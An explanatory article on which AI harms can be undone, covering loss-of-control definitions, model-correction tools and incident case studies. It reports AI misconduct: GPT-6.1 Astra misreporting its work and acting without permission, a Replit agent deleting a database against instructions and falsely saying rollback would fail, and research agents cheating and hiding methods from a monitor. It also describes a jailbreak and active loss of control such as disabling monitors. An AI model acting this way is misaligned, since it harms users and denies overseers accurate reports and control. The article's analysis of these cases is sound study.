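# Recoverable and unrecoverable AI harms, and the loss of the ability to correct

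## What does it mean for an AI harm to be recoverable?

A harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is recoverable if people can restore the person, organisation or society that suffered it to a state about as good as before, within a useful time. When a chatbot misbehaves today, the company behind it can usually withdraw it, put back an earlier version or train it further. Some researchers argue that certain future errors would be different because they would also destroy the means of stopping or changing the system. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about AI systems and the institutions that run them, and partly on what counts as recovery. People use the word for several things that need not happen together.

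### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce text (and often images, sound or computer code) in response to its input. It is built on a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

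Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. During post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. Developers don't write out the model's behaviour as instructions, and they can neither fully predict nor fully control it. Engineers can therefore rarely fix a fault in a model by finding and deleting a line of code.

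Developers then combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, filters for harmful requests and web access, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the developer's own staff or to the public. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line, with little or no human oversight. A person has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before much happens, but an agent may already have sent a payment or deleted files by the time anyone sees its mistake.

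### Four questions inside one word

Someone who asks whether an AI harm is recoverable may be asking any of the following:

- Can anyone make the victim whole?
- Can anyone stop or change the system that did the harm?
- Can society return to its former state?
- Do people keep the ability to correct the next error?

*Correction* means stopping or changing a system that is causing harm, and it can succeed even when the harm already done is permanent. The *ability to correct* is people's lasting capacity to notice a fault in an AI system and to stop, change or replace the system.

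An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A city council uses an AI agent to decide claims for emergency housing support. An update introduces a fault, and for five months the agent rejects valid claims from people who have recently moved. After a local charity complains, the council investigates, and engineers easily correct the fault by restoring the earlier version the same afternoon. Back payments put most claimants about where they would have been, but one man slept outdoors in January and died. Landlords who went unpaid for months have stopped letting to tenants on support, and they don't start again when payments resume. Meanwhile, to save on salaries, the council has let go the caseworkers who used to read the files. They were the only staff who could tell a wrong refusal from a right one, so the council is now less likely to find the next error.

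The ability to correct can also be lost before anyone is harmed or society has changed. Suppose the council spots the fault on the first day, before anybody has missed a payment, but the supplier has gone bankrupt and nobody else can alter the agent. Switching it off would halt every payment in the city.

Arguments about catastrophe depend on whether people can still correct AI systems. People can suffer terrible losses and then deal with the cause if they keep that ability, but once they lose it they have no protection against later errors. Correction requires several things, such as someone noticing the fault and reaching every copy of the system, and each can fail separately.

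### Three definitions of a harm that nobody can undo

Taken literally, "irreversible" describes everything that happens. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work is gone for good. Any act counts as irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. A permanent loss is also not necessarily a grave one. Losing wisdom teeth, for example, is permanent but calls for no special policy. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility works as "a kind of amplifier", which makes an already serious harm more serious. He compares this with the practice of American courts, where a plaintiff who wants a judge to block a project before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely and that the harm is serious.

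He also doubts that there is a clean line between reversible and irreversible losses. For many losses, it is more useful to ask how much time and money reversal would take. People can regrow a felled forest, though slowly and at great expense, but no amount of money can bring back the 200 people whom a certain level of air pollution might kill each year.

In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if what people can do is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never be able to tell whether it is enough. Sunstein's earlier paper explains why a remedy might fall short. People do not value a species, a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, so even a large payment may replace nothing. The claim is that such things differ in kind from money, not that they have infinite value.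 By this definition, the housing claimants who lost money suffered a reparable loss, while the man who died and his family suffered an irreparable one.

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026), a preprint on AI that proposes a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" for regulators, defines "effectively irreversible harm" as harm after which a return to functional equivalence is not feasible within a time that matters for governance. Functional equivalence is a looser standard than sameness. A rental market could have different landlords and rules afterwards and still house people as well as it used to. The time limit makes more harms count as irreversible, including damage that would heal by itself in a century, if a regulator has to act this decade. But the definition doesn't set a number of years, so the same damage could be called reversible or irreversible depending on the number chosen.

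Duseja applies the idea to synthetic misinformation that spreads through a population, defamation by AI-generated claims, and job loss from large-scale automation, and matches different kinds of harm to different legal responses. Job loss differs from the other cases because the system works as its makers intended. There is nothing in the model to repair, and it may still be impossible to return society to its former state.

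The most demanding definition of unrecoverable harm comes from philosophers who study existential risk. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risks as those that threaten the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) separates endurable risks from terminal ones. People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples its victims. Terminal outcomes exist at every scale, from a death or a life sentence to a genocide, and an existential catastrophe is the terminal outcome for humanity as a whole. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes such a catastrophe as confinement to a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed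 beyond recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can leave. The dystopia is closest to the worry about AI, because billions of people may still be alive in it but have no way to change course.

The definitions classify the same events differently. Sunstein's covers a loss of any size, provided nothing would make up for it. Bostrom's excludes anything humanity eventually recovers from, however long that takes. He calls a delay of several million years "brief" when measured against everything humanity could achieve. So the housing claimant's death is irreparable and effectively irreversible, but nowhere near existential. If world civilisation collapsed and people rebuilt it after a thousand years, the collapse would be irreversible for any government's purposes but would fall outside Bostrom's definition.

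He expects that people would rebuild after most collapses, and concludes that anyone who predicts a permanent one must explain why recovery would fail. Anyone who claims that an AI error would be impossible to correct must likewise explain why, because showing that the error would be very bad is not enough.

### Why scale and lost choices matter

Bostrom bases his threshold on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because if 1% survive, the rest of human history can still take place. He expected most people to disagree.

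Bostrom estimates the value of reducing the risk of human extinction. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of losing them all by one millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is then worth $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$ (a hundred million) lives in expectation. This assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Bostrom acknowledges that this is a simplification, and many people would reject it. The calculation shows how much a given probability of extinction would matter, but not whether any particular risk is real.

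Bostrom makes another argument in the same paper that does not depend on the number of people affected. He argues that people may be confused about what is worth aiming for, and if so they have reason to protect their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Economists use the term *option value* for the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Sunstein illustrates it with a virgin redwood forest: people who preserve the forest this year can still log it next year, but they cannot undo the logging. Similarly, an AI error that destroyed the ability to correct would do its own damage and also take away the choices people needed for dealing with later errors. A harm can therefore be unrecoverable even if its immediate damage is small.

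"Potential" is still a vague word. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion of existential catastrophe unclear, and discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The two definitions can give different answers. If a disaster leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a good future, the potential has arguably survived, but nearly all the expected value is gone. For AI, the expected-value definition looks more useful, because a government's ability in principle to shut down a system does little good if the government will almost certainly never use it.

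### Loss of control, active and passive

Writing on AI usually calls this condition *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer direct, change or stop AI systems that matter to them. Published definitions differ mostly over how lasting the condition has to be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition about regaining that ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

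*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for loss of control, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A merely erratic system would qualify. Claims that loss of control is likely, or that it has already happened, could therefore be true under the weak definition and false under the strong one.

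*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording and bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This is Sunstein's question about the cost of reversal, and here the answer could determine whether an emergency plan is of any use. The paper also distinguishes among the impossible cases, some of which would end in extinction and others in a poor future that continues indefinitely. Opinion is also divided on whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues cite the view that it is a psychological harm whatever follows, in contrast to the more common view that it is a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The council with the bankrupt supplier, for example, is in a dangerous state even before anyone misses a payment.

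The 2025 report also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, the system behaves in ways that undermine control, such as by disabling the software that monitors it or copying itself to another computer. It may do so because somebody designed or instructed it to, or without anyone intending it. In passive loss, people stop exercising control and hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they have come to trust the system's judgement. The council that dismissed its caseworkers had a small passive loss, which the agent did nothing to cause. If the agent had altered the records that caseworkers use to check refusals, the loss would have been active. Either kind could happen quickly or over many years.

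Active and passive loss of control call for different evidence. Bengio and colleagues, whose chapter on the subject covers only active loss, list three things that would have to come together: an AI system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both objections apply only to active loss. Passive loss requires no hostile propensity, and monitoring does little to prevent it if the people who would read its reports have left. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow their method from the engineering of safety-critical systems, make a related point about accidents in general, that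 the larger system can end up in a dangerous state even when every AI component operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

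## How are the faults of today's language models corrected?

Developers have seven main tools for correcting a language model. The quickest ones change only what surrounds the model, which can take a few hours. Slower ones change the weights or the company's rules for releasing the next model. Most corrections combine several tools, because a quick measure can limit the harm while engineers prepare a better one.

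### Seven tools, from hours to months

The fastest fix is usually to change the model's instructions. Before each conversation, a chatbot receives a system prompt containing the developer's instructions for how it should behave, and the developer can rewrite this prompt for all users at once. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, according to a post by its engineer Igor Babuschkin quoted in Fortune (2025). A new prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever tendency caused the problem, and a user's message may bring it out again.

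Filters, or classifiers, also sit outside the model. They are smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with some safeguards that users could not see. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the company's apology and its promise to make the safeguards visible that week. Filters leave the model's abilities intact, so anyone who finds a way past them (a "jailbreak") can still use those abilities. Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably innocent in order to catch more of the dangerous ones.

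Developers can also restrict access by switching off a feature or limiting a model to chosen customers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A restriction can take effect within hours. It reduces the number of people who encounter a fault but doesn't fix it for those who keep access.

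A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, and in the best-documented case it took about a day. Engineers need to know which update introduced the fault, but they don't need to understand the fault itself. A rollback removes the update's improvements along with its faults, and it brings back any faults the older version had.

Developers can try to correct a fault by retraining the model, which changes its weights. They collect examples of better behaviour, or reward it in training. The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so a change that corrects one fault can cause another, and developers therefore test whether the model has become worse at something else. The whole process can take days or months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that nearly two months passed between OpenAI's rejection of one model,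 GPT-6.1 Astra, and the release of its successor.

Changes to release tests and policy take even longer to have an effect, since they apply only to models the company has not yet released. The last tool is withdrawal, in which the developer stops offering a model or decides never to release it. Switching a model off can be quick, but users lose everything it did well, and some object. The training methods that produced the fault also remain in use unless the developer changes them.

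### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used four of these tools after an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of truth or good advice. The company described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, shortly after it rolled back the update, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. The updated model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

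The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about five days after the rollout began, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

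The sycophancy came from the model's training. OpenAI takes a pre-trained model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behavior depends on both the choice of signals and the balance between them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

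Invented numbers show how this can happen without any signal being plainly wrong. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

If the two signals count equally, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70, so training pushes the model towards flattery. This happens whenever the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the total weight.

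In its first account, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs data as part of its usual method but did not say the update had added a new signal. Even the fuller explanation is the company's "early assessment" of its own training, which outsiders don't have the data to check.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results, launched the update, and later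 called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake. The mistake was probably avoidable, because the A/B test measured how much users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block launches over behaviour problems, including unreliability and hallucination (confident invention), even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try models early and to publish fuller release notes. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised new training and new system prompts for the model. The rollback had only returned GPT-4o to its earlier level of sycophancy, which OpenAI described as "more balanced".

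### Three contrasting cases

xAI's trouble with Grok in July 2025 came from the instructions. On 8 July the chatbot posted praise for Hitler and antisemitic replies on X, in some cases without any prompting towards them. According to the company's statement, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and watching what changed. They blamed three lines, including one that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI stopped the public replies, although, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist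 content*, people could still chat with Grok privately. It then removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes part of a statement in which xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and thanked the users who had reported the abuse. That is a fair description of the trigger, but the model's weights determined how Grok responded to those three lines of instructions, and xAI did not announce any retraining. The behaviour might return if the same instructions were used again.

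The push to correct Claude Fable 5 came from outside Anthropic, which disputed that there was much to correct. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

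The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that its weaker models, and some from competitors, could do the same. It objected that if regulators recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, new releases would stop across the industry. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This history comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Even so, it shows that a government can have a model switched off within hours, although in this case it took 18 days to agree on what was wrong and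 what would be good enough to switch it back on.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September, after internal tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview republished by Mint, that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, saw no sign of a model going rogue and called Astra a faulty product that OpenAI was right not to ship.

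OpenAI had only recently made progress on one of these faults, reporting in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra lost part of that gain. Jain described a trade-off, since training that stops a model from giving up on hard tasks can also teach it to push past limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was indeed less "lazy" than its predecessor. Every new round of training can upset this balance, so developers have to test again for faults they believe they have fixed.

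According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the base model after the cancellation, began looking for the root cause, and planned more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

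### Automated retraining

Retraining is slow partly because people have to think of each fix, try it and check for damage elsewhere. AI agents may be able to do much of that work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment, run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

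Researchers chose ten faults, among them sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, and paired each with a small open-weight model. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any score for it. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and began again.

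For each benchmark (a standard test with a score), Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks for the same fault. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is about 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its whole score is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general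 knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations run with Petri, an automated auditing tool. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because when the agents optimised for only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

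For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the proposals of six people closed 20% on average. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't regard this as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

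The test closest to commercial practice used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72%. The test's result has less independent support than the others because both the target and the final score came from Petri.

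A second check caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Some agents tried to hide forbidden methods from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. They did not test whether the fixes survive extensive later training, which is a serious gap given what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

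The largest limit of such agents is that people must already have named and measured the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the agents would have had no score to improve. Where no reliable test exists, people have to judge the research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents spot, leaving developers confident in a fix that has failed.

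### Six conditions for correction

Each tool depends on circumstances that developers mostly take for granted. Six conditions cover them:

1. People notice the fault and trace it to something they can change. xAI had to find three lines among its instructions before it could remove them.
2. They can reach every copy of the system. A new prompt or a rollback corrects a model for everyone only if the developer runs all the copies.
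3. A sound fallback exists. A rollback needs an earlier version that works, and Anthropic's customers could turn to its older models while Fable 5 was unavailable.
4. Those in charge are willing to act. OpenAI gave up a planned launch over GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 only under a government order.
5. The system does not oppose the fix. Every tool assumes that the model won't hide the fault during tests or interfere with its own replacement.
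6. The fix outpaces the harm. Engineers have to finish the correction before the worst of the damage is done.

Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, engineers who have a good earlier version can roll back to it without knowing what caused the fault. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o before it had worked out which training changes were responsible.

The GPT-4o case met the first condition late. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, and staff recognised it only after the public had used the model for two days. The fault was easier to recognise because it showed up in ordinary conversations and users could complain about it. A model that misbehaved rarely, or only when nobody was checking, could have stayed in use much longer.

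OpenAI could replace the copies because it ran ChatGPT itself, and even then the replacement took a day. It also had a sound version to go back to, since users had been talking to the earlier one until the week of the update.

OpenAI was not willing enough to hold back the update before launch, because it gave good metrics more weight than the testers' doubts. Once the fault was public, the company acted within days. Reverting also did it little harm, since it lost only one update and kept its product.

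Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any attempt by GPT-4o to resist the rollback. The model was answering messages in a chat window and had no evident means of interfering with the servers that ran it, so the case provides no evidence about systems that do have such means.

The rollback may have come too late for some users, since someone who acted on a flattering answer during those five days could have suffered a loss that it could not repair. But the harm grew only as people used the updated model, so the update could do no more damage once they had the earlier version back.

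## Which harms remain after the model has been fixed?

How much harm remains after a correction depends on what was lost. People can often restore deleted data from a copy, but they cannot bring back someone who has died.

### Deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call *Raine v. OpenAI* the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. The parents allege that GPT-4o made Adam dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not stop them (Fortune, 2025).

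In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. OpenAI said the family had quoted the chats selectively, but it filed the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reported, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of them.

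Both sides accept that Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he died. They disagree about whether the chatbot contributed to his death, which no court has decided. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The coordination order lists the Raines' suit (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI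 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

The rulings so far are procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The judge had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would settle everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026), and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

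The dates bear on whether OpenAI has since fixed the faults in these cases. Adam died 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic update of GPT-4o, so rolling that update back restored a version close to the one he had been using, and possibly the same one. The rollback addressed the fault that OpenAI had noticed, but if the Raines are right, the older version had a worse fault that nobody had yet traced. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), those plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about its sycophancy.

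Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. An OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. Discontinuing the model affects future users but does not undo her parents' loss.

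The claims also continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the removal. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI alerted nobody. If they are right, the problem was not limited to GPT-4o.

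Plaintiffs in another group of cases say that OpenAI noticed the danger but applied too small a fix. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families have filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the killer's account the previous June, and that safety staff wanted to tell the police but their superiors overruled them. OpenAI closed the account, and the families allege that the killer opened another. The company acknowledges that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

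A court can award the families money and order OpenAI to change its products. Mathias's parents want both, including limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety. The attorneys general of eight US states also sued the company on 14 October 2026, alleging mainly that it had no basis for claiming its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Such cases can force corrections that a company would not make by itself. The families' loss is irreparable in Sunstein's sense, whatever the courts decide about its cause.

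### Deleted data

Lost data can be the easiest harm to undo completely, if somebody kept a copy. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, after he had told it to make no more changes. It then reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and got his data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and began to separate the databases that agents work on from those that customers depend on.

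The reports about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are weaker evidence than Replit's confirmation of what happened to Lemkin's database. In July 2026, users complained online that the model had deleted their files and databases, but nobody has reliably established the cause in each case. A person who finds an empty folder often can't tell whether the model issued the command by mistake, the software around the model mishandled it, or their own instructions were ambiguous. Complaints also can't show how often this happens, because people whose files are intact have no reason to post.

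Whatever the cause, users with a backup could recover, though the backup would lack any changes made after it. Suppose a shop copies its order database every night at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the original at 5 p.m. The shop loses 15 hours of orders, which it may be able to rebuild from its payment records, plus the time it takes to restore the copy. A shop with no backup loses everything it can't rebuild from such records.

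The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent whose password lets it delete both the database and the backups can leave the user with nothing to restore.

Wrong data that looks normal is harder to reverse than deletion, because missing data tends to be noticed quickly. Suppose the agent fills in some customers' addresses wrongly instead of deleting the shop's records, and the shop keeps each nightly copy for 30 days. If the staff notice after 10 days, they can take the right addresses from an older copy. If they notice after 45 days, every copy they still have contains the error. The time between a harmful act by a system and its discovery by someone able to respond is called the *detection lag*, and here a longer lag turns a recoverable loss into a permanent one.

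Even a perfect backup restores only the data. If a shop's AI agent has emailed customers or sent payments, the shop has to ask other people to help undo the consequences, and they may refuse.

### Leaked data and intimate images

Fixing a leak of private information doesn't remove the copies already made. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines find it. Many seem not to have understood the choice, and chats about their health, work and relationships turned up in Google's results. OpenAI withdrew the option within a day or so of the press coverage and worked with search engines to take the pages down. The news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had by then collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

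How far a victim can recover from a leak depends on what leaked. A bank can cancel a card number and issue a new one, which makes the old number useless to a thief, but nobody can replace a medical history.

Intimate images generated by AI are among the worst cases. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok had it edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress or sexualise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI limited the feature in January. This ordinary correction reduced the number of new images from one tool, but people who had saved the earlier pictures still had them.

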